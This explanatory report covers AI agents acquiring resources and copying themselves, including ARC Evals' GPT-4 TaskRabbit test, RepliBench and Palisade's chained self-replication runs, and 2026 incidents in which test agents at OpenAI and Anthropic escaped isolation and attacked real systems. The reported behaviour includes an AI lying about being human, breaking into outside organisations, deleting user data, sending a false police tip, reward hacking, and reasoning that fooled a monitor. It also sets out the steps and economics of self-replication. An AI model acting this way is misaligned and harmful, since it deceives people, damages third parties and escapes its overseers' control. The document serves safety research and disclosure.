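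## What a connected system can obtain, and whether it can copy itself

A thief who stole a model's weights would still need computers to run them on and money to pay for those computers. An agent connected to the internet could look for both on its own. What an agent can do depends partly on what it can reach, so a test in a sealed sandbox may underestimate what the same model could do outside. Researchers have also tested whether an agent can set up a working copy of a model on another machine. So far, people have done most of the copying, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

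### Abilities an agent can borrow

Suppose the town council publishes its street-party fees only as a scanned page, and the agent's model cannot read images. If the agent can download packages, it can install a program that turns scans into text. If it has an account with a computing company, it can rent a machine powerful enough to run a second model that reads images. If it has money, it can pay a person to type out the page. In each case the agent gains a new ability without any change to its original model's weights.

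In the best-known test of this kind, ARC Evals (later METR) examined OpenAI's GPT-4 for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. In one run, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site where people offer to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out.

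According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers set the goal and told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that it should hire a person to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and the details of a debit card holding $250. The group had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out each click and keystroke the model specified and described the resulting page to it in text.

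The model wrote the job advert, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account 16 minutes after first replying. But signing in required another CAPTCHA. The model wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would not have helped. The researcher replaced that sentence with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker sent an answer, and the site then presented one more puzzle.

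The worker then asked whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker answered the last puzzle too, but it had already timed out, and the researcher ended the run.

GPT-4 therefore never got into the account. It also didn't think of hiring someone, find the money or operate a browser. It did manage a hired worker through a text conversation, and for about $30 the worker provided an ability the model lacked. When the worker became suspicious, GPT-4 invented a false explanation. The researchers had not written that excuse, although they had given the model a false name, and they withheld the exact wording of their instructions.

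ARC Evals said it allowed this much help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time. In its later tests, researchers stepped in only when a model refused a task. Those tests also gave a reason not to rely on a single result. *ARC Evals new report* states that the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than an earlier version, which had received less of the final training that makes a model helpful and harmless.

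### What a model needs to copy itself

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the software around the model and everything they need to run. To produce one and keep it going, an agent would have to:

1. obtain its own weights
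2. rent a suitable machine
3. pay for it
4. install the copy and start it
5. keep the copy running, even if somebody tries to shut it down.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary program can copy its own file, but a language model normally cannot read its own weights. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT usually sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, so the weights are not in its sandbox. To copy them, it would have to break into the developer's network and get the weights out past any limits on uploads. If the weights are on the agent's own machine, it can copy them like any other file. If the developer has published them, any agent with open internet access can download them.

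An agent could also copy only the software around the model and have the copy keep sending requests to the developer. This would require far fewer resources, but the developer could disable any such copy by closing the account it used.

An AI agent has no legal identity and can't easily open a bank account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) therefore assumes that an independent agent would be paid in cryptocurrency and spend it directly on computing.

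### Testing the steps one at a time

In 2025, UK AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests that measures these abilities separately. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts would meet it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52).

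The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install a copy on a new machine and to keep access to that machine.

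A success rate of 60 percent on separate tasks implies a much lower rate for the whole sequence. If each of the five steps worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would work in about 8 percent of attempts (0.6⁵). The true rate could be higher, because an agent that fails to rent a machine from one provider can try another. It could also be lower, because a failed attempt to steal weights might alert the developer and end the effort.

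The AI Security Institute thought models at that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing, and one that succeeds at a simplified task may still fail at the real one.

### A complete copy in the laboratory

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole sequence in 2026. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second, named machine, copy a model onto it and start the model. They counted a run as a success if the copied model responded to requests. The table gives the results for most of the agents they tested.

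| Agent | Model it copied | Successes, leaving out runs where the agent refused | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 82 |
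| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 59 |

Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a model whose weights are public. The highest score, 81 percent, is therefore not a rate of self-replication. If the new copy of Qwen then tried to copy itself, it would have only Qwen's abilities and would succeed much less often.

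The results also depend on how researchers count refusals. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33 percent to 15 percent. Refusals are weak protection, however, because they varied with how the researchers described the task.

The newer Claude models improved most at the steps that UK AISI had found hardest for models. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the second machine in every run where it did not refuse, but it got a copy working in only 16 percent of them. Opus 4.6 gained control slightly less often but got a copy working five times as often. AISI's finding that models struggle to install a copy may therefore have been out of date a few months after it appeared, at least for simple machines with nobody defending them.

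Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could go on to copy itself. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, the model broke into the second machine and started a copy there, that copy did the same to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth.

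The researchers made this much easier than it would be on the open internet. They built each target with one simple security flaw and no defences, left login details where an intruder could find them, and told the agent which machine to attack. They also gave every target the specialised chips (GPUs) and storage the model needed. Few machines on the internet have suitable GPUs, and the researchers think finding one that is reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

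The agents did not have to pay for anything either, and nobody tried to remove the copies. The paper concludes that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That is a fair description of copying a model to an undefended machine and starting it there, but the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the copies could last.

### Ability and inclination

All these tests measure what an agent can do when told to. The AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite another experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and came under operational pressure.

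These findings are compatible, because an agent assigned to keep a service available has an ordinary reason to start more copies of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes such a test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent runs. An agent could therefore start copying itself to do its assigned work, without being told to spread.

### When copies could pay for themselves

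An agent that rents its machines has to earn money to keep going. Suppose each copy earns *e* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to host, and starting another copy costs *s* dollars. A copy then saves *e* − *c* each hour, and it has enough to start another after

*t* = *s* / (*e* − *c*) hours

Both copies then save at the same rate, so after another *t* hours there are four. The number of copies doubles about every *s*/(*e* − *c*) hours as long as *e* is larger than *c*. If *e* is smaller than *c*, every copy loses money and eventually shuts down, however good it is at copying itself.

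If *n* copies pool their savings, they don't each have to wait until they can afford a whole new copy. Their number then grows at the rate

*dn/dt* = *n* · (*e* − *c*) / *s*

This is the early growth equation for Code Red with *K* = (*e* − *c*)/*s*, so the doubling time is about 0.69 · *s*/(*e* − *c*).

The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, hosting costs $2 an hour, starting a copy costs $100, and each copy saves money separately.

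| Earnings per hour | Saved per hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | −$0.50 | A copy with $100 in reserve runs out after 200 hours |
| $2.10 | $0.10 | The number doubles every 1,000 hours, or six weeks |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | The number doubles every 200 hours, or about eight days |
| $4.00 | $2.00 | The number doubles every 50 hours, or about two days |

When earnings are close to costs, a small change in either greatly affects how fast the copies multiply. If copies earn $2.50 an hour and their host raises its price from $2 to $2.40, the doubling time goes from eight days to six weeks. Even at eight days, growing from one copy to a thousand takes ten doublings, or about 12 weeks, which is far longer than people had to respond to Slammer.

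Copies also have to last long enough to replace themselves. In the $2.50 case, a copy needs 200 hours to earn enough for another. If hosting companies find and close the average copy sooner than that, the number of copies falls even though each one is making a profit. Failed attempts also make replacement harder. An agent that gets a new copy working only one time in five, roughly the rate for Qwen3.5-122B, may have to spend up to five times as much for each success.

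There is little evidence about what an agent could earn. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single GPU able to run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so the blogging agent might just have covered its costs or lost money. Earnings per copy would probably fall as the number of copies rose, because copies writing the same sort of posts would compete for readers.

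### A simulated fleet that rented its own servers

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested the economics of self-replication with ordinary software instead of an AI model. Each server shared freely licensed videos, held a Bitcoin wallet, and followed fixed rules for renewing its lease or starting another server. The researchers ran the real code against simulations of the Bitcoin network and a server rental company.

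The fleet started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one closed on day 153. A server cost €98 a month, so the money could pay for about 102 months of rent on a single server. Copying spread that money over 33 servers, which left about three months of rent for each, close to the median server's lifetime of 90 days.

In a second run, the researchers paid the servers an income of ten times their rent, because about half of the payments failed to arrive. The fleet reached about 70 servers by day 60 and then stayed roughly between 40 and 80 for the rest of the 510-day run, because the researchers stopped the payments whenever it reached 60 and resumed them when it fell to 40. The run confirms that the software can grow when it has plenty of money, but the researchers did not test whether anyone would pay for the service.

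The fleet's operators could also have stopped it, because every server checked a shared code store once a minute and installed any change it found there. Whoever controlled the store could shut down all the servers at once, much as Shoch and Hupp stopped their worm at Xerox with a single packet. An AI agent's copies would have such a shutdown mechanism only if someone had built one in.

### Stolen machines

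A worm needs no income because it runs on machines that other people pay for. Palisade's agents spread in the same way, but they had to copy far more data. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up.

Air and colleagues point out that this is still fast compared with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intrusion. At one doubling an hour, a single copy could become a thousand in ten hours. That assumes every copy immediately finds another vulnerable machine with suitable GPUs, which they did not test. A company might also notice a large AI model running on its GPUs sooner than an ordinary intruder, because the model would use a lot of computing power that the company had bought for something else.

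METR took the prospect more seriously than UK AISI did. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, METR found in a 2024 analysis no decisive barrier to agents multiplying until they had computing power equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers. It suggested that agents could get income from fraud and obtain GPUs without a legal identity. The two organisations were mostly answering different questions, as UK AISI judged whether the models of 2025 could do this, while METR asked whether anything would reliably stop a more capable model.

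### Copies that people make

People can also spread a model's abilities by passing on its weights. Meta introduced LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan the next month and spread quickly across the internet. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the incident as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

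Meta had already sent copies of LLaMA to many people, so a single recipient could have caused the leak without breaking into anything. The files circulated as a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not stop the spread by shutting down one server. The leak was harder to clean up than a worm in one respect, because the people who downloaded LLaMA wanted to keep it, while the owners of infected machines want to get rid of the worm.

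Many researchers welcomed wider access. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary written soon after the leak, argued that open models had so far done much more good than harm, and that restrictions mainly held back people who obeyed them. A Stanford team had built an improved version called Alpaca but withheld its weights while it consulted Meta. Anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could use the leaked model without waiting.

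That argument concerned the models of 2023, but a developer that publishes the weights of a more capable model cannot take them back if it later changes its mind. The AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. It also cites estimates that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best private ones in 2025.

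Published weights also remove the first obstacle to self-replication. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that Qwen's weights were public and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

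## What happened when AI agents under test reached real systems

Palisade's agents broke into machines the researchers had rented for the experiment. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also broke into computers whose owners were not involved in any test. At OpenAI, agents got past a barrier that should have kept them offline. At Anthropic, the testers did not realise they had a live internet connection. In other tests, agents were allowed to use the live internet, but some did things there that nobody had asked for.

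The last column of the table gives the time until the developer knew what its model had done.

| How the connection arose | Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier failed | 11–13 July | OpenAI, mainly an internal research model | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took login details and four private code repositories | 9 days |
| Left open by mistake | January | Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | About 7 months |
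| Left open by mistake | April to July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted a user's account | Under 4 months |
| Left open by mistake | April to July | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Under 4 months |
| Left open by mistake | April to July | Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into a company's system and downloaded files | Under 4 months |
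| Allowed for the test | 18 July | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent police a false tip about a homicide | 72 days |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability by requiring an agent to use a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. In July, OpenAI was running the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were not supposed to be able to access the internet or communicate with one another, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and previously unknown flaws in it let them do both.

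On 9 July an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026), following Hugging Face's account, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, probably counting the earlier steps as part of it.

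Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted in the attack failed, but agents can easily keep trying.

METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore leaves out the earlier weeks, when the behaviour developed,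 and the week afterwards, when the agents went further into OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

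Nine days understates how long discovery took. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, eight weeks earlier, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed instances by the end of that month. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage, much as the Morris worm was noticed because it overloaded computers. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

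On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run again reached the internet, although the company had strengthened its isolation since July.

### Connections left open by mistake

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

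All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Irregular, the security company that had worked with RAND on model weights, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. When the model could not find the flag where it should have been, it attacked the real company's website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chat histories and deleted an account.

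Mythos 5, a more capable model, tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that ran the package all belonged to security firms checking new software for malware. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

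The internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's system. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts (written records of what a model did) that the first review had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and gave itself administrator access.

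Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, covering seven runs, and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare, though Anthropic relied on its own model to recognise them.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so people monitoring them live would have had time to step in. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. However, PyPI did not know the package came from an AI test, and Anthropic did not know that its model had published anything.

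Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios.

### Access granted on purpose

In one set of tests, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent). Anthropic's figure was six in 141,006 runs (about 0.004 percent). The two rates can't be compared directly as measures of how often the agents misbehaved.

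Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude *could have* obtained internet access. An agent that never found a connection could not have attacked anyone outside, even if it was willing to. A more useful rate would be based only on runs with a working connection, of which there were presumably far fewer. If there were only 73, Anthropic's rate would also be 8.2 percent. There may have been many more, but the number can't be determined from the published total.

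The two counts also measure different things. Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations, whereas an unsanctioned action can be much less serious. Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts, so six was a minimum. Four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and involved the same mistake about the same company, so they are closer to one accident repeated four times than to four independent cases.

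Neither rate is a good guide to everyday use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that hacking tests are "unusually likely" to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and working around obstacles. An agent filling in a street-party form has not been told to attack anything, but it can still do something on a live website that its user did not intend.

### Ordinary web tasks

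Anthropic published a report on 9 October about agents that had gone wrong on ordinary websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, where it filled in and submitted the form for tips.

In its message, the model claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal notes that the page had not described a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

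The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In another test, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* repeats a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process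 them.

Some other cases were more like hacking. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server, and used the flaw to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee, once in a test and once while working for an Anthropic researcher. Several models also got around limits Anthropic had placed on its web-fetching tools.

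Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). That description fits the university server incident well but the police tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking the model in the second case. Haiku 4.5 seems to have been writing example text for a form that happened to be real. Anthropic also thinks the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

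Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had little effect in the real world. But the police tip's limited effect was due more to a spam filter in Philadelphia than to anything Anthropic had done. The tests were ordinary, since standard web search benchmarks run on the live internet by default.

### How much the test setup explains

Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mainly on people setting up the tests badly. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. (The harness is the software around the model.) Claude had received false information about its connection and no limits on where it could look for the flag. Nobody had checked the connection beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened.

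Later experiments support part of this explanation. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from several points, this time giving the model a command it could use to end the exercise if the test environment had failed. When the replay started just after the target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns (rounds of reasoning and action). The Opus 4.6 version had tried to give up without such encouragement.

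OpenAI's test also contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages during the attack. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. This suggests that the same model can be much safer as a product than in a test with its safeguards removed.

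The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. Once online, some read the research paper and code behind ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the grader would check how they had found the flag. Most had already got the correct flag by cheating, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for material that might satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include this check, so the days the agents spent on the attack could not have improved their scores.

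A badly designed test does not explain why an agent that has run out of permitted options attacks somebody instead of stopping, because OpenAI agents in the same test behaved differently. Some read the messages, described the attack as unethical and refused to join. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

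### Whether the models thought it was a game

Anthropic's July account relied heavily on what Claude had believed. If a model thinks a company is part of a simulation, attacking it is part of the exercise as the model understands it. Mythos 5 did write many times that it was in a simulation. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that this PyPI was an imitation.

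In September, Anthropic tested whether the evidence justified that belief. It showed each result Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1 percent of cases. It could recognise the real internet, but once it had committed to an approach, it tended to explain away the evidence, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

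Mistaken belief explains even less of what the other models did. When Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's run and asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89 percent of the time. It had assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. It also said yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model always answered that nobody had. OpenAI's agents also knew Hugging Face was real, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead.

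Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to find out what would have stopped the models. The rates below count somewhat different actions for the two models, so they can be compared only within each model. Opus 4.7's rates include harmless steps such as reading a public page.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
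| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When there were signs that the network was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only the plain statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 percent of replays. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission.

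These results make it hard to accept mistaken belief as the main cause. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought nobody could get hurt, it should have been more cautious when it was less sure of that.

### Recklessness and its causes

By September, Anthropic was describing the second problem as recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. In one experiment, Anthropic added a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own work had followed. A single warning at the start of a 20-hour run would therefore be weak protection.

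Both companies suspect that training contributed to this behaviour through reward hacking. A model earns a reward in training for completing a task, and if it can earn the same reward by cheating, training may strengthen the habit of cheating. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to its research model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the test system, and that these attempts became more frequent during the run.

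Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this. It built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models on it, none of which attacked. It then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked in 38 percent of runs. The imitation was much easier than the real attack, so it tested willingness more than skill. Anthropic did not find a single cause in Mythos 5's own training for that model's biased reasoning.

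Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulations, though not well enough to rely on. In an imitation of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce.

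### How Anthropic revised its account

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summed up the September findings by saying that the environment had accidentally lied to the model and the model had believed it, which is much closer to what Anthropic had said in July.

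The July account had also described the behaviour of the research model, the most recent of the three, as somewhat encouraging because it stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic had warned against concluding much from one run. When Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays.

The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 52 percent chance of stopping within 130 actions (1 − 0.945¹³). But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to ignore it again, it could have continued much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

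The company's mistake in July also affects automated monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions. When the company ran it on Mythos 5's transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. It judged that no real harm was occurring because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. On the research model's transcript, however, it raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

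Anthropic's findings are still mostly a company's assessment of its own product, and depend heavily on other AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic now puts more of the blame on its models than it did in July, but still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

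## How AI developers have drawn the line since 2021

In 2021, OpenAI gave a language model live web access both during and after training. Over the next four years, AI developers sold agents that could read pages, operate a browser and act inside their users' accounts. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut internet access for models they were still training or testing, but left their released products connected.

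### WebGPT's text browser

In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, a paper about a version of the language model GPT-3 that looked things up before answering a question. The model received the current page as plain text and replied with one of a few commands. It could search Microsoft Bing, follow a link, scroll, find words on the page, go back, save a quotation, or stop and write its answer. It had no command for filling in a form, signing in or running code.

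The researchers also removed links to Reddit and Quora. Most of their questions came from a Reddit forum, and the model could otherwise have copied answers from it.

The paper briefly discusses what the model might have done with live access. If the browser had let it submit forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it had done this by chance, without being taught, and earned a better score, reinforcement learning would probably have made it a habit, because that training method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic later suspected a similar process behind the incidents of 2026.

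Nakano and colleagues considered the risk very low for WebGPT. The model could affect the outside world only by querying Bing and following existing links. A sufficiently capable system might turn even that into wider access, but WebGPT was far from being able to. They expected much more capable models to pose much more serious risks, and argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before connecting such models to the web, even during training. They suggested "tripwire" tests to help developers notice early if a model was exploiting its access.

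The first reason was somewhat weaker than it sounds, because following existing links can do harm. Google's Web Accelerator had deleted users' data that way, though it worked inside their signed-in sessions and WebGPT had no accounts to sign in to. More importantly, the researchers did not say how capable a model would have to be before the standard rose, or what would count as proof.

### Wider access for customers

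OpenAI brought browsing to ChatGPT in March 2023, as one of several plugins offered first to a small group of users. The browsing plugin could make only GET requests, which are meant for fetching pages. OpenAI said this limit reduced some safety risks without eliminating them, and that it excluded transactions such as submitting a form. A separate plugin let ChatGPT run code in a sandbox with no internet access. Other companies' plugins could place orders and make bookings, so the browsing plugin's ban on transactions did not extend to ChatGPT as a whole.

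That July, OpenAI turned off browsing for almost three months because it sometimes showed users the full text of pages they asked for, including paywalled articles. OpenAI did this to protect publishers, not because the model had caused problems on any website.

The next products clicked and typed on a screen as a person would. The table lists the main restrictions that developers announced or recommended at launch.

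| Launch | Product | What it could use | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use, a tool for programmers | A whole computer | Anthropic advised customers to use an isolated machine and an allowlist of sites, withhold passwords, and have a person approve important actions |
| December 2024 | Google DeepMind's Project Mariner, for selected testers | The browser tab the user had open | Asked before sensitive actions such as a purchase |
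| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | A browser on OpenAI's servers | The user entered passwords and payment details and approved orders; Operator declined banking transactions |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | A browser, code and connected accounts such as Gmail | Asked before important actions, required supervision for some, and refused bank transfers |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | The user's own browser | Blocked some categories of site and asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data |

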